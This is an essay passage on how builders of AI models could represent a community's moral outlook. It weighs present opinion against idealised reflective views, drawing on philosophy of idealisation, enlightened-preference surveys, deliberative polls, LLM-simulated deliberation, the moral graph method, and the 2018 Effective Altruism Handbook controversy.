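The definition leaves both "impartiality" and "well-being" open to interpretation. Members agree that impartiality rules out favouring people because of their nationality, but they disagree about how it applies to animals, people who don't exist yet, and tiny chances of enormous benefits. Because well-being could include enjoyment, donors who compared theatre companies in poor countries by the enjoyment they provide per dollar could satisfy the definition, though they would be unusual among effective altruists. The philosophy is therefore compatible with many movements, and the existing one also depends on its members' other beliefs, habits and friendships. A model of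 the philosophy should treat malaria, hens and AI as possible priorities; if it treats them as the obvious ones, it has also learned the movement's habits.

Some members would give to the hospice and also believe that every life counts equally. If they thought harder about this, they might stop giving to the hospice, decide that equality has exceptions, or conclude that a person may spend some money without trying to do the most good. Estimating how often each would happen requires evidence about members who have actually thought this through.

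Internal criticism takes the aim of doing the most good as given. It might still support giving to the hospice if people who allow themselves some personal giving stay generous for longer, but that is a claim about donors' psychology and could be false. A model that reasons this way could give the same answer as an official text that permits special concern for family, but for a completely different reason.

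If the standard is what is right, regardless of what the group thinks, even the aim of doing the most good can be challenged. Perhaps people owe something to those who cared for their dying parents, and a gift to them is closer to repaying a debt than to charity. Effective altruists' opinions wouldn't affect whether this is true. Many of them would accept that, because they want their principles to be correct and would revise them if they weren't. But their willingness to revise doesn't tell a builder which moral claims are correct, and someone has to decide that before the model can be trained to express them.

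### The argument for reflective views

Of the four standards, reflective views may seem the best compromise. They allow a model to correct members' mistakes without imposing an outsider's morality on them. The argument that they have authority over members' present views goes roughly as follows:

1. People's present views can be mistaken by standards that they themselves accept.
2. More information, better reasoning and fuller experience would remove many of these mistakes.
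3. Where a person's present view differs from the view they would hold after this correction, the corrected view has more authority for them.
4. What is true of each member in this respect is also true of the community.
5. So a model that speaks for a community should express its members' reflective views, even where they differ from the present ones.

It is hard to deny that a factual mistake can lead people to choose something other than what they want. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and choose box A because you think it is there, but it is in box B, so in a clear sense you want box B.

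The premise about authority needs more support, which philosophers have provided through theories that define what is good or right by how an idealised person would react. Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) analyses moral claims in terms of the reactions of an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth's observer is the same for everybody, so a model of its reactions would represent what is right rather than any community's reflective views.

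Other theories idealise particular people. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and logic. In 1986, Peter Railton added that the idealised person should advise the actual one. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make this worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

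Asking what idealised members would advise can lead to a different model from asking what they would think. Fully informed effective altruists would not need more research into which causes matter most, because they would already know, but they might still advise present members to fund it. A builder who adopts reflective views as the standard has to decide whether the model should express what idealised members would think or what they would tell the actual members to do.

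*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) counts Brandt and Railton among many defenders of theories on which a person's good depends on their informed desires. Another is Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* one respondent recommended to JoyOptimizer. The popularity of these theories is some evidence that the premise about authority is plausible. But Sobel defends the premise for claims about what is good for a person, and thinks it can be extended to a person's reasons for action. Sobel's argument uses the example of pineapple, which might benefit a person who doesn't yet want it. This doesn't establish claims about what people owe to others, which a model of a community's moral outlook would often have to make.

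Yudkowsky's proposal extends idealisation from individuals to groups. It was meant to guide a very powerful AI on behalf of all humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they converge. The condition about growing up together matters for a community because it lets people influence each other during the idealisation. Without it, a builder would be combining conclusions that each person had reached alone.

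Individual reflection wouldn't necessarily remove the contradictions that arise when a builder combines members' views. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all learned whether shrimp feel pain, the contradiction in their combined views would disappear, but three fully informed people who disagreed about values could produce the same pattern. The builder therefore has to justify the step from members' views to a community view separately, either by arguing that reflection would bring members into agreement or by giving a rule for handling the disagreement that remains.

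### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges the authority of corrected views more directly. Sobel summarises its central analogy, in which someone checks the time on a watch. It makes sense to replace the battery and clean the watch because this makes the reading more likely to match the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch.

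Enoch thinks theories based on idealised desires have the same problem. If a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first. If the improved desires are better at detecting what is good, then the good exists independently of them, and the theory has given up its claim that desires make things good. A theory based on actual desires avoids this difficulty but endorses too many obvious mistakes, such as the craving for milk.

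The same challenge applies to a model of a community. Suppose a builder claims that Catholics would reject the ban on contraception if they understood the arguments better. If the builder trusts these better-informed views because they are more likely to be right, then the standard is what is right about contraception, and those views are only evidence of it. The builder should then also accept other evidence, including arguments from people who have never been Catholic. To keep the better-informed views as the standard, the builder needs some other reason to prefer them to what Catholics think now.

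Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate idea of the options they are choosing between. A tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best might vary the order of the flavours or have the person cleanse their palate between them. These precautions ensure that the person is reacting to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used that morning. They don't assume that there is a correct favourite flavour independent of the person's taste. Similarly, a desire based on an accurate understanding of an option is a desire for that option, whereas an uninformed desire may be for something that doesn't exist.

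This seems to answer Enoch in many cases. A Catholic who rejects natural family planning because they have confused it with a less reliable method isn't really expressing an opinion about natural family planning. But the reply is weaker for disagreements that don't depend on what the options are like. Two effective altruists might have the same accurate picture of a world with many more people in it and still disagree about whether creating those people would be good. Learning more about the options would not help us decide whose opinion to follow.

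According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that a theorist may offer idealised desires as a revision of our ordinary concept of value, keeping what can be vindicated and dropping the rest. A builder could likewise openly treat reflective views as a useful standard without claiming that they reveal what members "really" believe. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends idealisation differently, arguing that a theory which bases a person's good on their attitudes has to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most such theorists have in mind.

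Members' own wishes can also give the builder a reason to idealise their views. Many effective altruists describe their views as best guesses and want to know where they have gone wrong, so correcting those views by a method they accept respects their wishes. This reason is more modest than one drawn from a general theory of value, and it doesn't cover members who never asked for correction, such as a Catholic who believes that obedience to the Church is better than private judgement.

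Even if idealisation can be defended, it might leave out something that people want from morality. *Subjectivism and moral authority* examines the worry that if what someone should do depends on what they would care about after idealisation, morality loses its apparent authority over people who don't care about it. The essay's example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its idealised concerns would presumably still be about paperclips. Similarly, if a cruel community would stay cruel after reflection, a model of its reflective views would recommend cruelty. A builder who can't accept that result is relying on a standard of what is right that is independent of the community's views.

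### Which idealisation, and what if they disagree?

In an earlier paper, "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel questioned whether giving a person more information is a single procedure with full information as its natural end point. A person can't know from experience what every possible life is like, because some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone with vivid knowledge of many other ways of living couldn't experience that life as the Amish person does. Living the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, since memories of the earlier ones would affect the later ones, and erasing the memories would leave the person unable to compare the lives.

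Connie Rosati raised a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). People appreciate different facts depending on their character and outlook, so someone who could appreciate all of them might have to be very different from the original person. It would then be unclear why the original person should accept the idealised person's judgement.

A Catholic who was fully informed about contraception would have to know what it is like to raise eight children without using it, to use it for 20 years without guilt, and to live as a celibate priest. Probably no one could appreciate all three from the inside and then weigh them from a neutral position. A model's builder can instead provide only the relevant information, but Catholics disagree about what is relevant. Some would include the testimony of saints and others medical statistics, and the choice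 could determine the result.

Another option is to let members choose the procedure by asking which ways of changing their minds they trust. Effective altruists might name controlled trials and arguments with critics, and Catholics might name prayer and spiritual direction. This has the advantage of using the community's own standards of good thinking. But members' trust in a procedure is itself an opinion that reflection might change, and the builder would already need a procedure for reflection to find out which one members would trust after reflecting.

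It is also not always clear whether an experience has informed people or indoctrinated them. Suppose that a member who doubts the importance of the far future spends a month at a residential course on the subject and comes home convinced. The organisers might think the member finally understood the arguments, while an old friend might credit the company of likeable people who all believed the same thing. The member now agrees with the organisers, but would do so under either explanation, so this agreement doesn't show which one is correct. If there were an independent right answer, we could ask whether the course had brought the member closer to it, but using that answer to choose the procedure would again make the standard what is right.

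Different reasonable procedures could lead the same community to different conclusions. For example, 60% of members might support a policy after reading the best evidence, 45% after a long debate with opponents and 70% after living with the people affected. The builder needs a reason to prefer one procedure before describing its result as the members' reflective view.

One reply is to follow Yudkowsky and have the model answer only where the results converge. In this example, it could say that support would probably be between 45% and 70%, but not whether a majority would be in favour. This is honest, but the model would have least to say on the questions where members most want guidance. A second reply is that the builder has to decide on a procedure rather than discover the right one. The builder then states the procedure and labels the output as what members would think after it. This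 seems the better reply for someone who needs a working model, although it gives up some of the original attraction of reflective views, because the result only has the authority of what members would think after a process that someone chose.

Another practical danger is that model-builders may fill in the idealised community's views with their own opinions, the easiest source when nobody can check what fully informed members would say. Critics of idealisation already suspect that philosophers design the procedure to produce the answers they want. Sobel replies that anyone trying to rig the result would be foolish to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. That defence works for a philosopher, who can leave the fully informed person's answers blank, but a model-builder has to supply them.

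### When reflection changes who belongs

Theories about one person's reflective views can assume that the same person begins and ends the reflection, though Rosati doubts this. But a community's membership can change during reflection, because some members might decide they no longer want to belong.

Pew's figures show how much this could matter. Out of 100 US Catholics, about 84 think the church should allow birth control. Suppose that reflection changes nobody's mind about birth control, but leads half of the 84 to leave because they disagree with the church too much. The remaining community has 58 people, of whom 42 favour allowing birth control, so support has fallen from 84% to about 72%. (By coincidence, 72% is also Pew's figure for weekly Mass-goers.) Reflection might instead lead some of the 15 opponents to leave because they find the church's members too lax.

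A builder could avoid the problem by keeping the membership fixed and asking what the present members would think on reflection, including those who would leave. This makes the target population clear, but the model might then represent the Church using the opinions of people who would reject it. If 42 of the 100 would no longer call themselves Catholic, it is odd to describe their views as the reflective views of Catholics.

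Counting only those who would stay after long reflection also biases the result, because they will tend to be the people who accept whatever the community considers essential. If everyone who rejected the declared principles left, the idealised members would all accept them, but their agreement would be no evidence that the principles could survive reflection. The builder would have selected for agreement, just as if they had defined members as people who accept the principles.

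Removing the people who would leave while ignoring those who would join would also be inconsistent. Effective altruists believe that their arguments should persuade people outside the movement, so its idealised version might include a large part of humanity, or almost nobody if the arguments are bad. Yudkowsky's proposal largely avoids this difficulty because it covers all of humanity, which nobody can leave by changing their mind. People can join or leave a forum or a church that way, so someone who trains a model on what its members would think has to say which members they mean.

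## Estimating what members would think on reflection

A builder who has decided which members to model still can't survey their reflective views, because most of the reflection hasn't happened. The builder has to estimate those views from something observable. Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, since most voters know little about politics and might want different things if they knew more. One of their methods is to adjust ordinary survey results, and another is to give a sample of the public a few days to read and argue. A newer method, from AI alignment research, is to ask people which of two values is wiser to act on.

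### Adjusting a survey for knowledge

In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his 1996 study, which compared the votes Americans cast in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". The results contradicted two arguments that some scholars had made for thinking ignorance does little harm, namely that voters rely on sensible shortcuts and that their errors cancel out across a large electorate.

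Political scientists call the estimated views "enlightened preferences". The analyst first surveys people on their opinions and background (such as age, income and religion) and gives them a factual quiz. American quizzes include questions about what office a named person holds or which party controls Congress, for example. The analyst then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the probability of each opinion from a person's quiz score and background. The formula can include interactions, extra terms that let the effect of knowledge differ between groups. For instance, learning more might make rich people keener on markets and poor people keener on government. Finally, the analyst sets everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leaves their background unchanged, and averages the new predicted probabilities.

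An invented example shows why the background matters. A community has two equal halves, A and B, and each member is either informed about a proposal or not.

| Half | Share informed | Support among informed | Support among uninformed | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% | 32% |

Actual support in the whole community is 60%, the average of 88% and 32%. Among informed members alone it is 80%, so it might seem that information would raise support by 20 points. But four out of five informed members belong to A, where the proposal is popular with everyone. The regression separates the two influences. If K is 1 for an informed member and 0 for an uninformed one, and G is 1 for a member of B and 0 for a member of A, the formula is:

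support (%) = 80 + 10K − 50G + 0 × K × G

The last term, the interaction, is zero because information adds ten points in both halves. Setting K to 1 for everyone gives 90% in A and 40% in B, so the adjusted estimate for the community is 65%. Information accounts for five of the 20 points, and the other 15 arise because A has more informed members than B.

Copying the best-informed members can even give the wrong answer about whether information raises or lowers support. Suppose that support among B's informed members were 20% instead of 40%, so that information lowers support in B. Actual support would then be 58% and support among all informed members 76%, but the adjusted estimate would be 55%. The informed members would be much more favourable than everyone else, although informing everyone would slightly lower support.

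Scott Althaus applied the method to a wide range of American survey questions in his 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports that he found the adjustment moved collective opinion by 6.5 percentage points on average, while the average effect on individuals was 12.8 points. The collective figure is smaller because some individual shifts cancel each other out. Adjusted opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government, which makes it harder to dismiss the method as a way of giving everyone the political views of professors.

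Ahlstrom-Vij also applied it to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. A Leave voter could reasonably question whether the increase comes from knowing more or from other traits of people who do well on such quizzes.

The method has to assume that, once the analyst has accounted for the measured background, no unmeasured difference between informed and uninformed people explains their different opinions. In the invented example, suppose the survey hadn't asked which half people belonged to. The regression would then compare all informed members with all uninformed ones and return 80%, the same overestimate as copying the informed. An analyst who had never heard of A and B wouldn't notice the error.

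The causation could also run the other way. The ten-point gap within each half might exist only because people who already liked the proposal read up on it. The survey results would be the same, but informing the rest wouldn't change anyone's mind, and the right estimate would be 60%. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post by an admirer of the method, raises this worry about using it for shoppers, since people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, probably because they liked reptiles first. According to the post, the problem is less serious in politics because few people study international trade for fun.

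Effective altruists, however, do study their causes out of interest. Someone who already worries about AI will read about it, and is then more likely to pass a quiz on it. Highly engaged respondents to the movement's survey leaned further towards longtermist causes than others did, but a model builder can't assume that knowledge caused this, because people who lean that way may find more to engage with. A survey that followed the same members over several years could show whether their opinions changed after they learned more.

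The builder also has to choose which traits to hold fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that holding nothing fixed gives a result that has little to do with any particular person, while holding all of a person's attitudes fixed leaves nothing for information to change. Althaus compromised by holding fixed demographic facts and broad allegiances such as party and religion. This is harder for a community whose members share an allegiance. With Catholics, for example, holding Mass attendance fixed assumes that learning more about the Church wouldn't change how often anyone attends.

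Even a good estimate covers only part of what people mean by reflection. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, quoted in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, defines enlightened preferences as those people would have with perfect information, including what they would know after living with the consequences of each choice. No quiz measures such complete knowledge, but Ahlstrom-Vij replies, plausibly, that people who know obscure political facts usually know a great deal else. Ahlstrom-Vij also doesn't claim that the fully informed versions of people are ideal.

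This method gives a builder a percentage for each question, but no reasons. Because the analyst estimates each percentage separately, the majority views can contradict each other, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's did. The builder also can't infer much about any particular member from the percentages, since some people would not change their minds however much they learned.

### Deliberative polling

Researchers can inform some people and survey them again instead of estimating the effect of information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s for this purpose. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging how language models influence their users. It describes the polls' goal as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think if they had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

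The organisers survey a random sample, then give the participants briefing materials that a committee with differing views has checked for balance. The participants usually spend a long weekend together, discussing the issues in small groups with trained moderators and agreeing on questions to put to panels of competing experts. At the end they answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. They do not vote or try to reach a consensus, which should reduce the pressure to agree with the group. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

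America in One Room, one of the best-known deliberative polls, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019 and used 844 others as a control group. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The poll covered 47 policy proposals, 26 of which sharply divided Republicans from Democrats at the start. Opinion on some proposals changed greatly over the weekend.

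| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Fund a bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

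These are among the largest changes, and other opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 to 10, Democrats' average support for the Paris climate agreement rose from 8.9 to 9.06 and Republicans' from 3.7 to 4.54. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 divisive proposals. The control group's opinions changed very little.

Fishkin and colleagues also found that people who began at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so the important comparison is with control-group members who started at the same extremes. The difference between the two groups was significant on every proposal.

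We can attribute the changes to the weekend because there was a control group, but we can't tell which part of the weekend caused them. Participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts, and got to know a dozen or so strangers whom moderators had encouraged to be polite. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a problem for the statistical method, which treats knowledge as what changes people's minds.

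Althaus's reply is also a criticism of deliberative polling. Ahlstrom-Vij explains that for Althaus, being informed means having ways of thinking and a store of political knowledge that take much longer than a weekend to acquire. A briefing booklet may have little effect because it doesn't make anyone informed in this sense. So the two methods might give different answers because they estimate the results of different kinds of reflection, one resembling years of following politics and the other a few days of organised argument. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both methods to the same respondents and found with each that political awareness has a strong impact across a range of policy areas. This doesn't show that the two methods give the same estimate of what an aware public would think.

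The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to using discussion to improve people's views. He argues that groups tend to move further in the direction they already lean, because members mostly hear arguments for that side and compare themselves with people who share their leaning. Fishkin and colleagues accept that this happens in ordinary conversation but argue that balanced materials, mixed groups and confidential answers counteract it. Their results support this argument, at least for groups that contain both Republicans and Democrats.

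Deliberation could work differently in a group drawn from a single community. If 90% of a church's members agree about something, a random group of 13 will probably have one or two dissenters, and even a balanced booklet may not make up for having so few. Fishkin and colleagues also think they found large effects because many participants had never seriously considered the other side's case, which is less likely to be true within a single community. Effective altruists who have argued about AI and malaria on a forum for years have already heard the other side, so a weekend of discussion might change their views much less.

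It is also unclear how long the changes last. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in America in One Room eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to engage in civil society in the long run. Fishkin and colleagues note that some effects faded, but that differences in voting intention were still dramatic more than a year later. A builder who wants the participants' reflective views has to choose between their answers at the end of the event and those from the following year. Participants who changed back may have forgotten what they learned, or the occasion may have swayed them only temporarily. Asking them to recall the main arguments at the later date would help to distinguish these explanations, because someone who remembers the arguments and has still changed back has presumably not just forgotten.

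Averages can also hide changes in individual opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. Support that others expressed in a discussion strongly predicted opinion change, especially when the arguments were well justified. This gives some support to the idea that reasons change minds, but it is also consistent with social influence, and the analysis can't fully rule out other causes. To model the whole spread of views, the builder would need each participant's answers before and after deliberation, since the average can stay the same while individuals change their views.

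Effective altruism could probably afford a deliberative poll, but nobody has a complete list of its members from which to draw a random sample. The movement's conferences are not a substitute for such a poll, because attendees choose whether to go and which talks to hear.

### Simulating the deliberation

A cheaper option is to simulate the deliberation with language models. The builder writes a short profile for each of several hundred members, has a model answer as each one, puts the simulated members into discussion groups and records their conclusions. This would estimate reflective views without asking any members to take part, if the simulated discussion changed opinions as a real one does.

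*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) checked this against a real deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organising committee later released individual records from the first survey, whose respondents were the pool for the panel. The researchers used these records to create 498 agents (simulated participants) for each of six language models, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents gave an opinion, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

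Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction, rising to 59.3% after they studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, whereas studying the issue slightly raised it among the real panel. After the debates, support was between 31% and 49%, so all six simulations ended with a majority against resuming construction, unlike the real panel. Predicting no change in the panel's initial view would have missed the final figure by about two points, while the closest simulated debate missed it by ten.

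When the researchers asked the models directly, they correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. To test whether this information affected the results, the researchers repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant, but no model's results moved more than two points closer to the panel's.

Another part of the study suggests that the agents weren't persuading each other. Jang and colleagues used 640 Korean profiles and eight other policy questions, and put three agents from each side in a group. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and the transcripts looked like good discussions, with reasons on both sides and replies to others' points. The researchers then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same positions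 as they had after discussion. In the reactor simulation, agents were less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than the same argument with no source. When the researchers labelled the argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides.

These results don't rule out every simulation. The simulated panel lacked the real panel's expert presentations and moderators, and five facts about a person are probably too little to predict their opinions well. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. An agent built from a member's forum posts would have much more information about that member, but its builder would still have to show that it starts with the member's opinions and changes them for the same reasons the member would.

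Jang and colleagues distinguish between whether a simulated deliberation meets an ideal of balanced, reasoned discussion and whether it resembles how people actually deliberate. A simulation used to estimate members' reflective views needs to meet the second standard. A simulated Catholic who calmly weighs every argument and then abandons the ban on contraception is no evidence about Catholics unless real ones would respond in the same way. To build this kind of normative model through simulation, the builder therefore first needs a descriptive model that accurately predicts how members deliberate. Jang and colleagues think simulated discussions are more promising as a way to bring out arguments for people to inspect, though they had no data to test this. A builder could collect arguments from the simulation and put them to real members.

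### Asking members which values are wiser

The moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman propose in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, uses judgements that members can make now as evidence of what they would think on reflection. Each arrow in the graph runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given situation. The researchers tested it with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics.

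Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 would ask what good the rule protects or ask about a time when the participant had lived by it. The aim was to find out what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice. GPT-4 turned the results into a short "values card", which the participant could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

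GPT-4 also looked for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on another, and wrote a story about someone who moves from the old value to the new one. Participants read three of these stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers consider a new value wiser if someone who has learned to act on it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the pair became an arrow in the graph. Participants agreed, for instance, that helping people articulate their own understanding is wiser than giving them a list of diverse viewpoints.

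To choose the best value for each situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gets credit for both judgements, even from people who never compared D with B. The paper compares this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, which may lead to someone few people would have named at the start.

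The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which each value seemed wiser than the one before. About 89% of participants thought their value was in a fair position. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as more judgements came in, although it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. It was the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* treats this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. That would be a real advantage over copying the views of informed members, but the evidence is one value in one scenario, and the value came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

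For the donor who wants to give to their father's hospice, one effective altruist's card might describe noticing who has cared for you and finding ways to thank them, while another's might describe noticing people whose suffering is easy to overlook. Members could then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from either value to a third, such as keeping a modest sum for debts of gratitude and giving the rest where it helps most. Nobody has to imagine being fully informed, so the method avoids some of the philosophical doubts about reflection. It is much less useful for factual disagreements, such as whether shrimp feel pain or how likely an AI catastrophe is, which probably account for many of the movement's arguments about priorities.

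The stories are the weakest part of the procedure. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and then asked participants whether the person had become wiser. The paper acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to give half the participants an equally convincing story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also thought this person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' judgement.

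Even without this problem, participants might endorse a value in a story but find it unhelpful in their own lives. To check, researchers could ask them a year later which value they used when they faced a similar choice.

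## Arguments for describing and for idealising

A builder needs a good reason to estimate what members would think on reflection, because doing so is slow and uncertain and a survey could show what they think now. One possible reason is that a movement trying to find the truth is more than its present opinions. Another is that a model of those opinions might stop them from improving. But idealising a community can mislead people about its members, and it gives whoever writes the ideal power that the members never granted.

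### Misrepresentation

The simplest argument for describing a community is about honesty:

1. Someone who offers a model as the voice of a community claims that its answers are what the community thinks.
2. Idealisation replaces some of those answers with ones the community doesn't give.
3. For the replaced answers, the claim is false, and it will mislead people who rely on it.
4. So nobody should offer an idealised model as the voice of a community.

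Suppose a model advertised as "the voice of American Catholics" has been trained to follow official church teaching. A journalist asks it whether the church should allow birth control, it answers no, and the journalist reports that American Catholics want to keep the ban. Even if the teaching is correct, the report is false, because 84% of American Catholics in Pew's survey thought the church should allow birth control.

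One could object that the same answer would have been true if the builder had labelled the model "what official Catholic teaching implies". *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) draws on a relevant distinction from the philosophy of language, between assertives and directives. An assertive is an utterance meant to represent how things are, and we judge it as true or false. A directive, such as a request or a piece of advice, is meant to get the listener to do something, and we judge it partly by whether the listener has reason to pursue its goal. "Most members would advise against this gift" is an assertive about members. "Don't make this gift" is a directive, and it misrepresents the members only if someone attributes it to them.

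A defender of the argument can reply that the label has to reach the reader. People copy an answer into an article or a group chat without the explanation, but they often keep the community's name, which suggests that the members hold the view. This is a fair point about presentation, but it doesn't rule out idealising. It requires a builder to attach the standard to the answer itself. The objection also applies to a descriptive model with a badly chosen sample, which misrepresents the members and has no label to warn readers.

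### The 2018 Effective Altruism Handbook

Effective altruists had a dispute of this kind before anyone trained a model on their writings. In May 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) released a second edition of its Effective Altruism Handbook, a collection of essays and adapted conference talks. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Max Dalton (2018) hoped that it would become a reference point for newcomers and that local groups would share it with their members.

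One commenter on the forum replied that the handbook didn't represent effective altruism as they understood it. AI took up 45.7% of the pages about causes, although only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had named it as their top cause. The articles on animals and global poverty spent more than half their length on reasons someone might not choose those causes. The commenter thought readers would believe the community had agreed that AI mattered most.

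A second commenter defended the proportions by counting a different group, the staff of organisations that had recently posted updates in the movement's newsletter. The results were very different from the survey figures for people who worked full-time at non-profits.

| Population | AI or the far future | Global poverty | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents employed full-time at a non-profit, by top cause | 11% (AI only) | 44% | 6% |
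| Staff of organisations in the newsletter, by the organisation's focus | 66% | 22% | 12% |

A third person objected that the newsletter count left out effective altruists who fight poverty from inside governments and development charities, which have no reason to send the newsletter their news. The defender, who had already doubted that any such count should determine the number of pages, gave another reason for the tilt, writing that highly involved people favour AI and the far future because they "have better access to the balance of reason". This changes the subject from what effective altruists think to which of them are right. A builder would have learned very little from the votes, since Forum users gave the critic's comment a score of 20 and the defender's 22.

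CEA's answer also mixed different kinds of reasons. Dalton explained that AI risk needed several articles because it is an unusual cause and easy to misunderstand. That is a good reason for a long explanation, however many members support the cause. But CEA also told a reader that it had chosen the content by its best guess about where effective altruists should focus, which was on improving the long-term future. So the editors had followed a normative standard, while the title suggested a guide to the whole movement. Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely, and promised that the title page and introduction would make clear that this was CEA's project and that others would have chosen different essays.

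CEA later accepted in *Mistakes we've made* that the handbook "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but actually gave the views of some of its staff. It concluded that it should have either changed the handbook or made clear what the content represented. A model-builder has the same two options, though the list of mistakes suggests that they are harder to carry out than they sound. From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered various longtermist causes but left out global poverty, then the most popular cause in the survey. A course that CEA ran from 2021 had a similar slant until 2022. CEA had known about the problem since at least 2018, so a builder with a favourite cause should probably not rely on good intentions.

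### Self-correction

The handbook's defender thought that good reasoning should count for more than numbers. Helen Toner's 2014 essay *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* provides the material for a more careful argument. Toner points out that feminism and secularism each answer a question, such as whether men and women should be equal. Effective altruism asks one, which is roughly how to do the most good with the resources one has. Its supporters should therefore want other people to persuade them that a different cause is better. From this, someone could argue for idealising as follows:

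1. Some movements are committed to finding the true answer to a question, and to changing their answer when they find a better one.
2. The present opinions of such a movement are provisional, but its commitment is lasting.
3. A good model of a movement represents what is lasting about it.
4. So a good model of such a movement gives the answers that its methods support, even if most members haven't reached them yet.

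The first premise doesn't hold for many communities, including any church that regards its central doctrines as settled, and it isn't clearly true of effective altruism either. Toner wrote in a comment that the essay was meant to change how people feel and think about the movement, not to define it formally. A reviewer thought the essay described what the movement aspires to be more than what it is. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good*, by someone who had spent a year in close contact with effective altruists, reports that the movement had mostly seemed like a community based on ideology, although many members wanted it to be a question.

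Even if the premise is true, the conclusion goes further than Toner's essay does. If effective altruism is a question, a model that gives an answer misdescribes it, whether the answer is the correct one or the popular one. A descriptive model can represent the commitment to self-correction more directly, by reporting how confident members are and what evidence they think would change their minds.

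The more serious objection is that the builder's opinions can pass as the group's, as they can with reflective views, because nobody can look up which answers a movement's methods support. Two sincere effective altruists, one worried about AI and the other about hens, could each build a model of "where effective altruist thinking leads" and find that it leads to their own cause. A user who disagreed with either model would seem to be disagreeing with effective altruism, when they were disagreeing with one of its members.

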